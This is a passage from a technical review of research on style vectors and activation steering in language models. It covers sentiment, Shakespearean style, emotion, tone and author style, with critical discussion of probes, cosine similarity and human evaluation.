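Tigges and colleagues studied one property in models that only continue a text. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024), from the German Aerospace Center, applies probing and steering to three, using Yelp reviews for sentiment, the Shakespeare pairs for writing style and GoEmotions for emotion. The model is Alpaca-7B, a 2023 version of Meta's first LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is long out of date, but the paper is still unusual in studying all three properties in one model with one method.

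### Two ways to make a style vector

A style vector, in the paper's terms, is a steering vector for one category, such as joy or Shakespearean English, at one layer. Konen and colleagues made style vectors in two ways. The trained kind starts with a separate vector for every sentence:

1. Give the model an empty prompt and add a random vector of 4,096 numbers to the activations at one layer.
2. Measure how improbable the model now finds a target sentence, for instance a short Yelp review.
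3. Adjust the vector by gradient descent to make the sentence more probable, leaving the model's own weights alone.
4. Repeat until the model writes the sentence, or for at most 400 rounds.
5. Throw the vector away if its loss is still 5 or more, because such vectors tend to produce ungrammatical text.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters introduced vectors of this kind in 2022. By the account in *Activation Addition*, a 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues, they reproduce their sentences almost perfectly, but each one needs its own run of gradient descent. To change a sentence's style, Subramani and colleagues added the average vector of the target style and subtracted that of the source style. This requires knowing the source style, and six emotions would need 30 such differences. Konen and colleagues subtract the average of everything outside the target style instead:

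v(joy) = (average vector of joyful sentences) − (average vector of all other sentences)

One vector per emotion is then enough.

The activation-based kind uses the same subtraction but needs no training. The researchers run each sentence through the model once and record the activations. *Activation Addition* had done this with pairs of prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and Konen and colleagues used whole classes of labelled sentences instead. They don't specify how they combine the activations of a sentence's tokens into one vector.

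With two classes, an activation-based style vector is simply the mean difference. The vector for negative reviews is the vector for positive reviews with the sign reversed, so the method assumes one sentiment scale with two ends. With six emotions the geometry is less obvious. Let m(s) be the average activation for emotion s, and M the average of all six of these averages. If the classes are equally large, then

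v(s) = m(s) − (sum of the other five averages) / 5 = (6/5) × (m(s) − M)

Each vector points from the mean of the six emotions towards one of them, so the six vectors add up to zero. Steering towards joy therefore also steers away from the other five, on average. This follows from subtracting the mean and would hold even if the model represented the six emotions independently.

Training took far more computation than the other method, so Konen and colleagues limited it to sentences of at most 50 characters and to layers 18, 19 and 20, where steering had worked best in a small pilot study.

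| Dataset | Usable trained vectors per layer | Training time | Sentences available for recording activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 470 | 150 hours | 542,000 |
| Shakespeare | 491 | 150 hours | 18,395 in each style |
| GoEmotions | 89 | about 100 hours | 5,000 |

Recording activations took at most eight hours per dataset on the same GPU. For Yelp, training averaged about six minutes per usable vector, and activations were recorded for at least 19 reviews a second.

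The two methods also differ in that a trained vector contains whatever makes the model write a sentence, while an activation contains whatever the model computes when it reads one. If both methods led to the same direction, that would be good evidence that the model uses the same representation of style for reading and writing.

### How well the probes separate the classes

Konen and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on either the recorded activations or the trained vectors of individual sentences. They report results for one layer at a time because combining several layers improved the results only slightly.

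On Yelp, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.97 from the third layer onwards, with a maximum of 0.99. Konen and colleagues take the near-perfect scores at layers 18 to 20 as support for steering there, but the scores vary so little from the third layer onwards that they barely distinguish good layers for steering from bad ones. The probe may also be detecting individual words such as "delicious" and "rude", which are common in reviews, because three layers can combine only limited information across a review.

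For Shakespeare, the activations reached 0.96 and the trained vectors reached 0.80. Konen and colleagues conclude that writing style is harder to tell apart than sentiment. The scores fit that conclusion, but text length may also contribute, because a Yelp review usually gives the classifier more words than a line from a play.

GoEmotions has six classes here, so the paper reports a micro-average AUROC, which treats every combination of comment and emotion as a separate yes-or-no case and ranks all the cases together. With all the samples, activations from layer 19 scored 0.90. Chance on this measure is 0.5 only if the emotions are equally common. If they aren't, a classifier can beat 0.5 without using the text, by always giving the common emotions higher scores. GoEmotions is very unbalanced. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues,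 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports 19,440 comments expressing joy and only 814 expressing fear, out of 36,278 with one of the six emotions. In those proportions, a classifier that ignored the text would score about 0.80. If the 5,000 comments in the earlier paper were as unbalanced, the probe did learn something about emotion, but much less than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

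On the 89 comments for which training had produced a usable vector, the classifier scored 0.74 with activations and 0.82 with trained vectors, the reverse of the order on Shakespeare. Layers 18 and 20 gave similar results. Konen and colleagues suspect that the sample is too small and leave ruling out a statistical anomaly to later work. The small sample is the most likely explanation, because 89 comments leave at most a few dozen for testing, and the classifier has to fit 4,096 weights per emotion. A classifier that ignored the text may even score 0.74 or higher.

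There are two other possible explanations. The 89 comments are not a random sample, since they had to be short and the optimisation had to succeed on them. Also, a trained vector must contain enough information to make the model write every word of the comment, including any emotion word, while an activation at layer 19 need not, especially if it comes from the last token.

### Style or vocabulary in the Shakespeare probe

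Each line in the Shakespeare pairs appears in both classes, so subject matter cannot separate the classes, which is a major advantage over Yelp. A probe can still use anything that changed in the translation, including archaic words, word order, spelling, contractions, metre and perhaps length. Readers will probably take the claim that Alpaca "encodes Shakespearean style" to cover more than archaic words such as "thou" and "hath".

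A short calculation shows how far those words alone could take a probe. Suppose that a share q of the original lines contain an unmistakably archaic word, that no modern line does, and that the probe detects nothing else. It ranks the marked lines correctly and guesses on the rest, for an AUROC of

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

A score of 0.96 would need q = 0.92. The activations reached 0.96 even on the 491 short texts used for the trained vectors, none longer than 50 characters, or roughly ten words. It seems unlikely that 92 per cent of such short lines contain a "thou", a "hath" or something equally obvious, so the probe probably uses weaker clues as well. These may still be individual words, such as "sir", "shall" and "pray", because many weak clues can add up to a strong classifier.

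Konen and colleagues don't include a test that would settle this. The simplest is to train a classifier on word counts alone and see whether it also reaches 0.96. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes four models for the capabilities that a user's query requires, similarly trains classifiers on single words and word pairs, on word and character sequences, and on sentence embeddings from a separate model. These classifiers use the same 1,600 queries as its probes. Only the part of a probe's score that exceeds such baselines needs to be explained by the language model.

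Editing the test lines would be more informative. Without retraining the probe, one could replace "thou" with "you" and "hath" with "has" in the original lines, and make the opposite replacements in the modern ones. If the probe relies on vocabulary, its predictions should change. If it relies on syntax or rhythm, they should mostly stay the same. One could also test the probe on other texts. A probe for archaic English should also respond to the King James Bible, while a probe for Shakespeare in particular should separate his lines from those of other playwrights of his time. A high score on the original dataset would not distinguish between these possibilities.

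The pairs also allow a check on the steering vector. Subtracting the class averages gives the same vector as averaging the differences within pairs. However, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains, the pairing affects how closely each individual difference matches that average. If most lines changed in nearly the same direction when translated, this would favour a general shift of style, while widely scattered differences would suggest separate word substitutions.

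### Steering the answers to 99 questions

To test steering, Konen and colleagues wrote 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 subjective ones, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" They added the style vectors at layers 18, 19 and 20 and scored the answers with classifiers.

On the subjective prompts, the Yelp vectors moved sentiment in the intended direction. The activation-based vectors had the stronger effect, and steering towards positive worked better than steering towards negative. Since the activation-based vectors for positive and negative are opposites, the asymmetry must come from the model or the scoring. A direction computed from restaurant reviews changed what Alpaca wrote about holidays, which is some evidence of transfer. The test was fairly easy, though, because seven of the 49 subjective prompts are about food or drink and another asks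 for a review of headphones. On the same prompts, the activation-based GoEmotions vectors markedly raised the score of the intended emotion.

Steering hardly changed the sentiment and emotion scores on the factual prompts. Konen and colleagues welcome this, since a user who asks for the boiling point of water presumably wants a neutral answer. But they scored nothing else, so the result doesn't show that the answers stayed correct.

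Konen and colleagues also compared the vectors with a plain instruction, such as to write the answer in a positive manner. The instruction had almost no effect on sentiment on average, but a considerably larger effect on emotions. Its wording is rather mild. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses their emotion-steering setup, instructs the model to respond as if it felt the emotion and to express it clearly, which is a fairer comparison for a steering vector. It also balances the data, with 500 sentences for the target emotion and 500 drawn from the other five.

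At high steering strengths, the text becomes repetitive. A trained vector for sadness at strength 1 turned a description of a fictional character into "sadly sadly sadly". A headphone review was still fluent at 1.2 but had become "great great great" repeated over and over at 1.9. The paper introduces the headphone example as steering towards negative sentiment, but the answers get more enthusiastic. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, later found the same repetition at high strengths when they steered summaries.

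Repetition also distorts the scores. VADER, the program that measured sentiment, works largely from a list of positive and negative words, so it rates a string of "great" as very positive. The emotion scores have a similar weakness. Steering with trained GoEmotions vectors seemed to work for every emotion except disgust and surprise, but when Konen and colleagues read the outputs, they found mostly repeated keywords at strengths of 0.75 and above. A rising classifier score is therefore meaningful only where the text is still readable.

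The strong emotion results for activation-based vectors used all the recorded activations. When Konen and colleagues limited these vectors to the same 89 comments as the trained ones, the text was more stable, but steering worked poorly on the subjective prompts. The answers leaned towards joy, and steering towards disgust had little effect. A good part of the activation-based vectors' advantage therefore comes from averaging thousands of sentences. That is still a practical advantage, since recording activations takes little compute, but it is weak evidence about which method finds the better direction from the same data.

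The evidence for Shakespeare consists of examples. When asked to define happiness, Alpaca with the Shakespearean vector at strength 1.6 described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow" and commends itself to the Lord. The answer contains neither "thou" nor "hath", so the vector evidently did more than insert the two most obvious words, which fits the calculation above. But the result reads more like an old sermon than a play, so "archaic and solemn" may describe the direction better than "Shakespearean".

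### Why restaurant reviews steer towards food

Konen and colleagues noticed that the Yelp vectors often biased the model's answers towards food. When they asked about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.2, the answer described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner. They attribute this to datasets encoding the characteristics of their domain as well as the target style.

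This needs a refinement. If positive and negative reviews mentioned food equally often and in the same way, the food component would cancel in the mean difference, however many restaurants the dataset contained. A drift towards food therefore suggests that positive Yelp reviews talk more about food, or talk about it differently, and that negative ones spend more of their words on waiting, prices and rude staff. In symbols, if u is the direction for sentiment and f the direction for food,

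v = (difference in sentiment) × u + (difference in food) × f

and adding v to an activation adds both parts. The size of the second part depends on the collection of reviews, and nothing in the calculation marks it as unwanted.

According to the formula, steering towards negative should push the model away from food, which could be tested. One pair of examples in the paper is consistent with this. Asked about a vacation, the model mentioned "all the delicious food" when steered towards positive, but described racist abuse and an assault at a beach when steered towards negative, with no mention of food in the excerpt printed in the paper.

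A few examples are weak evidence, however, and the family prompt is a poor test because most descriptions of a family's day include meals. Diallo and colleagues print a newer model's unsteered answer to nearly the same prompt, and it mentions bacon, toast, spaghetti and meatballs. Even a vector that only made approving adjectives more likely would make "delicious" more likely, and the model would naturally follow that word with something to eat. Counting food words in the answers to all 99 prompts, with and without steering, would show how large the drift toward food is. Testing a vector computed from reviews matched for how much they discuss food would show whether the drift comes from the mean difference.

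The emotion vectors have no single topic like food, but they too change what the model says as well as how it says it, even though Diallo and colleagues define style as the manner of expression and compare it to a filter laid over the same facts. In the unsteered answer, the father of the 1980s family has an office job and an ordinary home life. In the answer steered towards sadness, he works long hours in a factory for little pay, and his children feel unloved. The answer steered towards anger describes a family too poor to own a washing machine, which might anger a reader, but its tone isn't angry at all. Comments labelled with an emotion differ from other comments in the events they describe as well as their wording, and the mean difference includes both.

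### What human readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues asked whether people notice the effect that the classifiers had measured. They switched to an uncensored community version of Llama 3 8B because style vectors worked better in it than in other models, so steering probably looks more effective in their results than it would in those models. They computed activation-based vectors from 53,994 GoEmotions comments, with neutral comments as a seventh class, and added them at every layer.

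The steering strengths ran from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. They are smaller than those in the earlier paper, but the vector added at each layer stays in the residual stream, so the additions accumulate. A strength of 0.15 in 32 layers adds up to 4.8, compared with 3 for a strength of 1 in three layers. The comparison is rough because the vectors differ in length from layer to layer.

Each of 19 prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents", had 48 answers, one for each of six target emotions at each of eight strengths. At strength 0, the text was the same for all six emotions. Diallo and colleagues recruited 227 English speakers online and kept 190 after excluding those who did badly on a short test of recognising emotions or rushed through the task. Each participant read all the answers to one prompt in random order, with ten participants per prompt. They rated each answer from 0 to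 7 on how strongly it expressed each of the six emotions and on how comprehensible it was. The table gives the average rating of the emotion the vector was meant to produce.

| Target emotion | Strength 0 | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
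| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |

Steering didn't increase surprise, which fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at full strength. Surprises can be pleasant or unpleasant, so the average over surprised comments may have no distinctive direction. Readers also disagreed about surprise much more than about the other emotions.

The paper recommends a strength of about 0.15, at which the text remains as clear as without steering, but people's ratings of the target rise by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. The large effects begin at around 0.25, where the text is already less clear. For disgust, comprehensibility was 5.83 without steering, 5.70 at 0.15, 4.66 at 0.25 and 2.77 at 0.35. The trade-off is better for fear, which scored 5.22 at 0.25.

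The abstract reports effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, in partial eta squared, which is the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. These figures are for the target emotion. For disgust, the figure reflects how much the disgust ratings differ between texts steered towards disgust and texts steered towards other emotions, averaged over all strengths. The figures for steering strength are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear. The most relevant figure is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of strength on the ratings depends on the target emotion, and it is 0.238 for disgust and 0.179 for fear. All of these effects are statistically significant, and they support a solid effect of steering, though a smaller one than the abstract's figures suggest.

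The study has no random-direction control, but the six vectors partly serve as controls for one another. If any disturbance of the activations made a text sound disgusted, the joy vector would have raised disgust ratings, but it lowered them from 0.72 to nearly zero. The control is imperfect because the vectors are not scaled to the same length. At equal strength, a longer vector changes the activations more, so the table doesn't show whether disgust is easier to steer than anger or simply has a longer vector.

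Similar emotions were much harder to separate. At a steering strength of 0.25, readers rated texts steered towards disgust about as angry (2.97) as texts steered towards anger (2.95). The two vectors could share a large component, perhaps for unpleasantness in general. But anger and disgust also go together in ordinary life, so readers may see anger in a text that expresses only disgust. Comparing the vectors' cosine similarity with the readers' ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

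The emotion classifier also performed poorly here. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. For most emotions, its scores did follow the average human ratings as steering strength increased, with correlations from 0.758 for anger to 0.985 for disgust, but the correlation for surprise was only 0.157. The abstract presents the mean correlation, 0.776, as agreement about text quality, but the correlations are between emotion ratings. Each correlation is also calculated from only eight points, and two sets of scores that both rise with steering strength will correlate highly even if they differ on how much emotion a text contains.

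Individual readers varied a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the reliability of a single reader was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions that responded, while the reliability of the average of ten readers was between 0.71 and 0.87. A vector can therefore reliably shift how an audience perceives a text without predictably affecting a given user.

### Classifying steering vectors is not comparing directions

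Konen and colleagues probed and steered the same model with the same data, but their paper doesn't show whether the probe and steering directions coincide. Their classifiers predict each sentence's label from its vector, and a high AUROC shows that the probe's weight vector w separates the labels well. However, they steer with the style vector v, and they report no cosine similarity between w and v. They also report none between the trained and the activation-based style vectors.

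A made-up example with two coordinates shows why a high AUROC cannot stand in for the cosine. Suppose that one coordinate records sentiment. The averages of positive and negative reviews differ by 1 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The other records food. There the averages differ by 3, but reviews vary enormously, with a standard deviation of 5. The mean difference is then v = (1, 3). If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives

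w = (1/0.25², 3/5²) = (16, 0.12)

The classifier almost ignores food and achieves an AUROC of 0.998. Its cosine with the mean difference is only 0.32, an angle of 71 degrees. The mean difference would achieve an AUROC of just 0.68 as a detector, and steering with it would add three units of food for every unit of sentiment. In this example, the excellent probe and the drift towards food come from the same data and don't contradict each other.

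The probe and the mean difference may agree more closely than this in real activations. Their cosine was 0.991 in the film-review experiments, but the template there had removed most of the differences that could make them diverge. The Yelp data keeps those differences, so the cosine there could well be much lower. Konen and colleagues could have computed it, since their recorded activations yield both vectors. At 4,096 dimensions, a cosine much above 0.03 would exceed chance. It would also have been useful to report the AUROC along the style vector, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering is more reliable when the classes are well separated along the steering direction.

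No later study appears to have probed reviews, Shakespeare and emotion-labelled social media posts together and compared the probe weights with steering vectors. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) comes closest in its choice of material, since it uses the same pairs of Shakespeare and modern English as Konen and colleagues. It learns directions with one method and uses them to detect and steer properties, but it uses the Shakespeare pairs only for steering. It applies the resulting direction at every layer, sometimes together with a second direction, such as one for dishonesty. Its detection benchmarks cover properties such as hallucination and toxicity.

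Khan and colleagues compare emotion and sentiment directions on tweets and reviews, and Sadeghi and Becker compare probing and steering directions for sentiment. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with the weights of its GoEmotions probes, so its probing and steering directions are identical by construction. None of these studies includes the Shakespeare pairs, so the angle between a probe for archaic English and the steering vector that produces it still seems to be unmeasured.

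## Formal, casual and personal style: what one sentiment direction leaves out

The Yelp vectors included food as well as sentiment because positive and negative reviews differ in more than sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of positive and negative texts with far fewer other differences, and measured how much of the difference between them a single sentiment direction captures. The direction captures nearly all of the average difference over many pairs of texts, but less than a third of the difference in a typical single pair.

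### 221 events, sixteen texts each

Du and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 300 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes a reservation time, and the customers either hear about it clearly or get a confusing message and have to wait. GPT-4o then wrote eight descriptions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and the writer's peers). The formal version of the bad outcome mentions "unnecessary delays for the patrons", while the version for children says that "people had to wait longer". All 16 descriptions passed the quality filters for 221 events, which gives 3,536 texts of one or two sentences.

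The analysis always compares a positive and a negative text about the same event in the same tone. Both mention the restaurant and the reservation, so those cancel in the subtraction. The event's topic can no longer be mistaken for sentiment, as food could be on Yelp. But the outcomes still differ in content. For example, one message is clear and the other confusing, a difference with no counterpart in texts about a disappointing film festival.

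### Deltas, the shared direction and the residual

For an event s and a tone or audience u, the sentiment delta is

Δ(s,u) = h(positive text) − h(negative text)

The shared direction B is the sum of the deltas from 155 training events, scaled to length one. In other words, it is the mean difference. The residual is what remains of a delta without its component along B:

R(s,u) = Δ(s,u) − (Δ(s,u)·B)B

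Du and colleagues computed these at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with both mean pooling and the last token, and tested them on 33 other events. The average test delta had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with B, depending on the model, the pooling and whether the texts varied in tone or audience. But B accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical individual delta, so the angle between them was around 60 degrees. The abstract gives this result as 83 to 91 per cent of the length remaining after B is removed. Those figures are higher than the 70 to 83 per cent of squared length that remains, because a vector that loses 30 per cent of its squared length keeps √0.7, or 84 per cent, of its length.

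A small example shows how the two results fit together. Take four deltas, with the shared direction as the first coordinate:

(1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, −2)

Each delta has a squared length of 5, of which the first coordinate contributes 1, or 20 per cent. Averaging the deltas keeps this shared component and cancels the rest, leaving (1, 0, 0), which has a cosine of exactly 1 with the shared direction.

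Real residuals cancel only partly. If each of n deltas has a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated residual of length 2, the average keeps a residual of length 2/√n or so, and its cosine with B is about

1/√(1 + 4/n)

Each test average covers 33 events in four versions, so n is 132 and the formula gives 0.985. If the four versions of an event all had the same residual, there would be only 33 independent residuals and the cosine would be 0.944. The measured values lie between the two. Averaging deltas that each lie about 60 degrees from B should therefore produce a cosine of roughly 0.96. This value is good evidence that the mean difference is stable across events, but it doesn't show that sentiment has only one dimension.

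B can still detect sentiment well when it carries only 20 per cent of a delta's squared length. In the example, the positive text scores exactly 1 higher along B than the negative text in all four pairs. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would carry only about 0.02 per cent of the squared length.

### Tone and audience in the residual

The residual could consist entirely of details about each outcome. To test whether it also reflects tone, Du and colleagues averaged the training residuals for each tone and assigned every test residual to the tone with the nearest average. As a baseline, they shuffled the tone labels within each event many times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting accuracies. Accuracy with the true labels exceeded this baseline by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and by 5 to 33 for audience.

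Whatever a tone adds equally to positive and negative texts cancels in the delta, so this result concerns how tone and sentiment combine. The step from bad news to good has a different direction in formal prose than in casual prose. Word choice may well explain this. In the formal restaurant text, the change was "inadequately communicated", and in the casual one, "we got a confusing message". GPT-4o wrote all the texts from one definition of each tone, so the pattern may also reflect its habits. Du and colleagues don't report what share of the residual comes from tone and audience, and most of it could still come from the particulars of each outcome.

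The averages for four tones span at most three dimensions once their common mean is subtracted. For both tones and audiences, one dimension accounted for 67 to 82 per cent of the variation between the averages, and two accounted for 90 to 95 per cent. An even spread would give 33 and 67 per cent. Du and colleagues found much the same subspaces when they estimated them from the test events alone.

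In the erasure test, the researchers removed the three-dimensional tone or audience subspace from the test deltas and measured how well the labels still separated. The separation scores fell to between 46 and 64 per cent of their original value. Removing three random dimensions left them at 100 per cent, as expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. The subspaces from shuffled labels are a better control, and removing those left the scores at 97 to 99 per cent. The tone subspace therefore carries over to new events. But the researchers erased it from recorded activations, not from a running model as in amnesic probing, so the test doesn't show whether the model uses it.

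### Steering Llama from one tone to another

Du and colleagues then steered Llama's tone. For each tone, they took the average activation of its texts, subtracted the average over all four tones for the same events and outcomes, and removed any component along B. They present the experiment as a test of the residual structure, but the vector comes from a different part of the activation. Suppose that the activation of a text in tone u is

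h = event + t(u) + y·(b + m(u))

where y is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, t(u) is what the tone adds whatever the sentiment, b is the shared sentiment, and m(u) is the tone's effect on how sentiment appears. The delta is 2b + 2m(u), so t(u) has cancelled. The steering vector averages over positive and negative texts, so it keeps t(u) and loses m(u). Successful steering would show that tone has a direction of its own, and would leave open whether Llama uses the residuals of the sentiment deltas.

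Each prompt stated an event and its outcome and asked for one sentence in a given tone, while the vector pushed towards another tone. The researchers kept the 152 of 160 prompts for which Llama wrote in the requested tone without steering. GPT-4o then blindly compared each sentence steered towards the target tone with four alternatives: an unsteered sentence and sentences steered with a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. It preferred the target-steered sentence in 564 of 608 comparisons, or 92.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different company, preferred it in 93.6 per cent of the same comparisons. The 608 comparisons are not fully independent, because each of the 152 target-steered sentences was judged four times. The weakest result was for steering from enthusiastic to restrained, where the target-steered sentence won 22 comparisons and lost 9 against the sentence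 steered towards a wrong tone.

The push was 50/√4096, or 78 per cent, as long as the activation at layer 20, far larger than the 1 to 5 per cent that Khan and colleagues use. Even so, only one steered sentence had an obvious formatting fault.

GPT-4o classified 150 of the 152 steered sentences (98.7 per cent) as keeping the requested positive or negative outcome. Llama's prompt had already stated the outcome, which makes this result less impressive. Du and colleagues also didn't test the tone vector with its component along B left in, so the result doesn't show that removing it protected the sentiment.

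Human evaluation was limited. One annotator checked 40 pairs of texts for tone and 40 for audience, and found the intended labels, events and sentiments correct in every pair. With no errors in 40 pairs, the true error rate could still be around 7 per cent. No human judged the steered sentences. In the only test on human writing, one person wrote formal and casual versions of 20 outcomes from ten new events, and the formal-to-casual direction ordered 18 of the 20 pairs correctly. Guessing would do as well about twice in 10,000 attempts. Nine of 2,000 random directions did as well, a higher rate than guessing, probably because the pairs resemble one another. Du and colleagues rightly use the stricter comparison with random directions.

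The test of steering for an audience, from specialists to children, used only 20 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the text steered for the audience over text steered with a random direction in 19 cases, but five of the 20 audience-steered texts had visible faults. There is good evidence that tone is a steerable direction in Llama, but only preliminary evidence for audience.

### From a tone to an author

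A prompt can name a formal or casual style, but an individual's way of writing is harder to isolate. Topic is also a worse confound for personal style, because people tend to write about their own subjects. *Frontier Models Need Only One Text to Unmask Its Human or AI Author* (2026) shows how much topic can reveal. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked for a junior and a senior researcher who work on the topic. The model named at least one of the actual authors for 53 per cent of the papers, and for 12 per cent when it was given five keywords instead.

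Studies of personal style in activations control for topic much as Du and colleagues do, by comparing texts with the same content. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took headlines, tweets, paper titles and longer texts by thousands of users. For each text, they had GPT-3.5 write a generic version from the same input, such as a headline for the same article. They recorded Llama 2's last-token activation for both versions and averaged the differences over each user's texts to get that user's steering vector. *SteerX* (2025) warns that vectors built from a person's whole history can still capture content unrelated to their preferences.

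The researchers also trained a separate logistic regression for each user on the same kind of pairs. The average AUROC was above 0.85 at every layer and higher in later layers. They interpret this as evidence that Llama encodes user-specific style, but each classifier only had to distinguish a person's writing from GPT-3.5's, so it could succeed by using features that nearly all human writing shares. Testing one user's probe on another user's texts would show how much of the signal is personal.

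Steering raised the word overlap between Llama's tweets and the user's own from 0.251 to 0.283, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For paper abstracts, the gain was negligible (0.2056 to 0.2060). Some of the vectors reflected recognisable habits. For one headline writer, the tokens closest to the vector included a colon, "for", "What" and "Need", and the writer's headlines were full of "Tips for" and "What Parents Need to Know". Zhang, Liu and colleagues also steered with the weights of a logistic regression and with a principal component of the differences. All three methods improved the output, and the mean difference performed well despite its simplicity. They had both a probe direction and a steering vector for each user, but did not report the cosine similarity between them.

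### How much of an author survives when the topic is fixed

Popp, Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of topic directly in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026). They collected AI paper abstracts written by 203 authors before modern chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write new abstracts from outlines of the papers. A classifier then guessed who wrote each abstract by finding the most similar abstracts among the authors' others.

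| Source of the abstract | Attributed to the right author |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5% |
| Qwen, told nothing about the author | 31.0% |
| Qwen, steered with the mean difference | 34.5% |
| Qwen, steered with a vector predicted by a trained network | 35.0% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned and shown three of the author's abstracts | 49.8% |
| The author | 53.2% |

Topic alone gets the classifier more than halfway to its score on the authors' real abstracts. Steering adds 3.5 or 4 points, which is seven or eight abstracts out of 203. On a second set of 328 authors, new to both the classifier and the trained network, it added 3.3 and 5.5 points, so the effect is probably real but small. Fine-tuning scored far higher on this measure but badly damaged the text. In comparisons judged by a language model, its abstracts beat the human originals only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent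 for the mean difference.

The two kinds of steering vector were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.03 to −0.05, but worked about equally well. If a probe direction has a cosine of 0.9 with one of two perpendicular vectors, its cosine with the other can be at most 0.44, and no direction can have a cosine above 0.71 with both. A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore doesn't show that the vector is ineffective, because the probe may be much closer to another effective vector.

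However, the vectors may not capture an individual author's style. Popp and colleagues subtract Qwen's abstract from the author's, so the mean difference includes whatever generally separates human abstracts from Qwen's. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish imitation of an author from a general shift towards human writing. When they asked the fine-tuned model to write up one author's paper in another author's style, the classifier identified the second author 0.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Either the style didn't carry over to a new topic or the classifier couldn't detect it in one.

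Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of such a general shift in literary prose. In *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, they had GPT-4 rewrite passages from classic novels and essays in neutral language, then computed mean-difference directions in Llama 2 for five qualities, such as ornateness and emotionality. All five directions shared a strong component leading from the neutral rewrites to the literary originals. They removed this component from the five directions and kept it as a sixth, then steered neutral passages towards Burke, Orwell, Stevenson and Austen by adjusting all six. Their method scored better than the alternatives on similarity to the originals and in ratings by two people, whose agreement was moderate.

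Famous books were probably in the model's training data, a problem that Reddit posts and abstracts mostly avoid. In one of the paper's examples of added ornateness, a plain sentence about a friendly lady is rewritten with the phrase "all affability and condescension", which is how Mr Collins describes Lady Catherine in *Pride and Prejudice*. The rest of the steered sentence is his too. Measuring style by overlap with the original counts this kind of recall as style. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), which tests models on identifying who wrote short literary passages, also finds that model families differ in how they balance recognising style with memorising the source.

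### Several directions for one author

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, split an author's style into aspects such as tone, perspective and structure. For each aspect, they had a language model rewrite a sample of the author's text in the opposite style, then subtracted the rewrite's activation from the sample's. The resulting vectors shared a common component. Removing it left the vectors with 63 per cent of their length on average, and most pairs then pointed in somewhat opposing directions.

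This resembles the shared direction and residuals of Du and colleagues, but part of the pattern follows from the method. Every vector starts from the same sample, so they would be similar even if the rewrites had nothing in common. If the sample and the rewrites were scattered independently at equal distances from one point, the cosine between any two vectors would be about 0.5.

The steering results are better evidence that the remainder matters. With the common component alone, the steered text scored 0.267 for similarity to the author's style. Adding the remainder at 1.5 times its normal strength raised the score to 0.359, and adding it in reverse lowered it to 0.153. The remainder by itself made the text less like the author's, so it helps only when combined with the common component.

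Tran and colleagues also checked for copying, which can inflate such scores. On Reddit posts, the wording of their outputs had an overlap of about 0.04 with the author's sample, compared with 0.41 to 0.59 when the model was simply shown the sample and asked to imitate it. Human readers preferred their outputs to those of TinyStyler, a small model trained for this task, in 114 of 185 judgments that were not ties, but this doesn't establish that readers would recognise the author.

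Overall, there is little evidence that personal style corresponds to a direction. A convincing test would steer the same passage with the vectors of two human authors who write on the same subjects, then check whether readers or a classifier can match each version to the right author. The topic and any general shift towards human or literary writing would affect both versions equally, so neither could explain a correct match. None of these studies reports such a test among its main results.

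## Emotion probes moved between datasets and languages

Transfer is easier to test for emotion than for personal style, because researchers have labelled anger, joy and fear in tweets, headlines, plays and conversations. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) ran the widest test in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. They looked for a small set of directions that represent emotion in one artificial dataset, then measured how well those directions fit human writing in several languages. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, each before and after instruction tuning, and Ministral 8B.

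### Fifty directions from rewritten sentences

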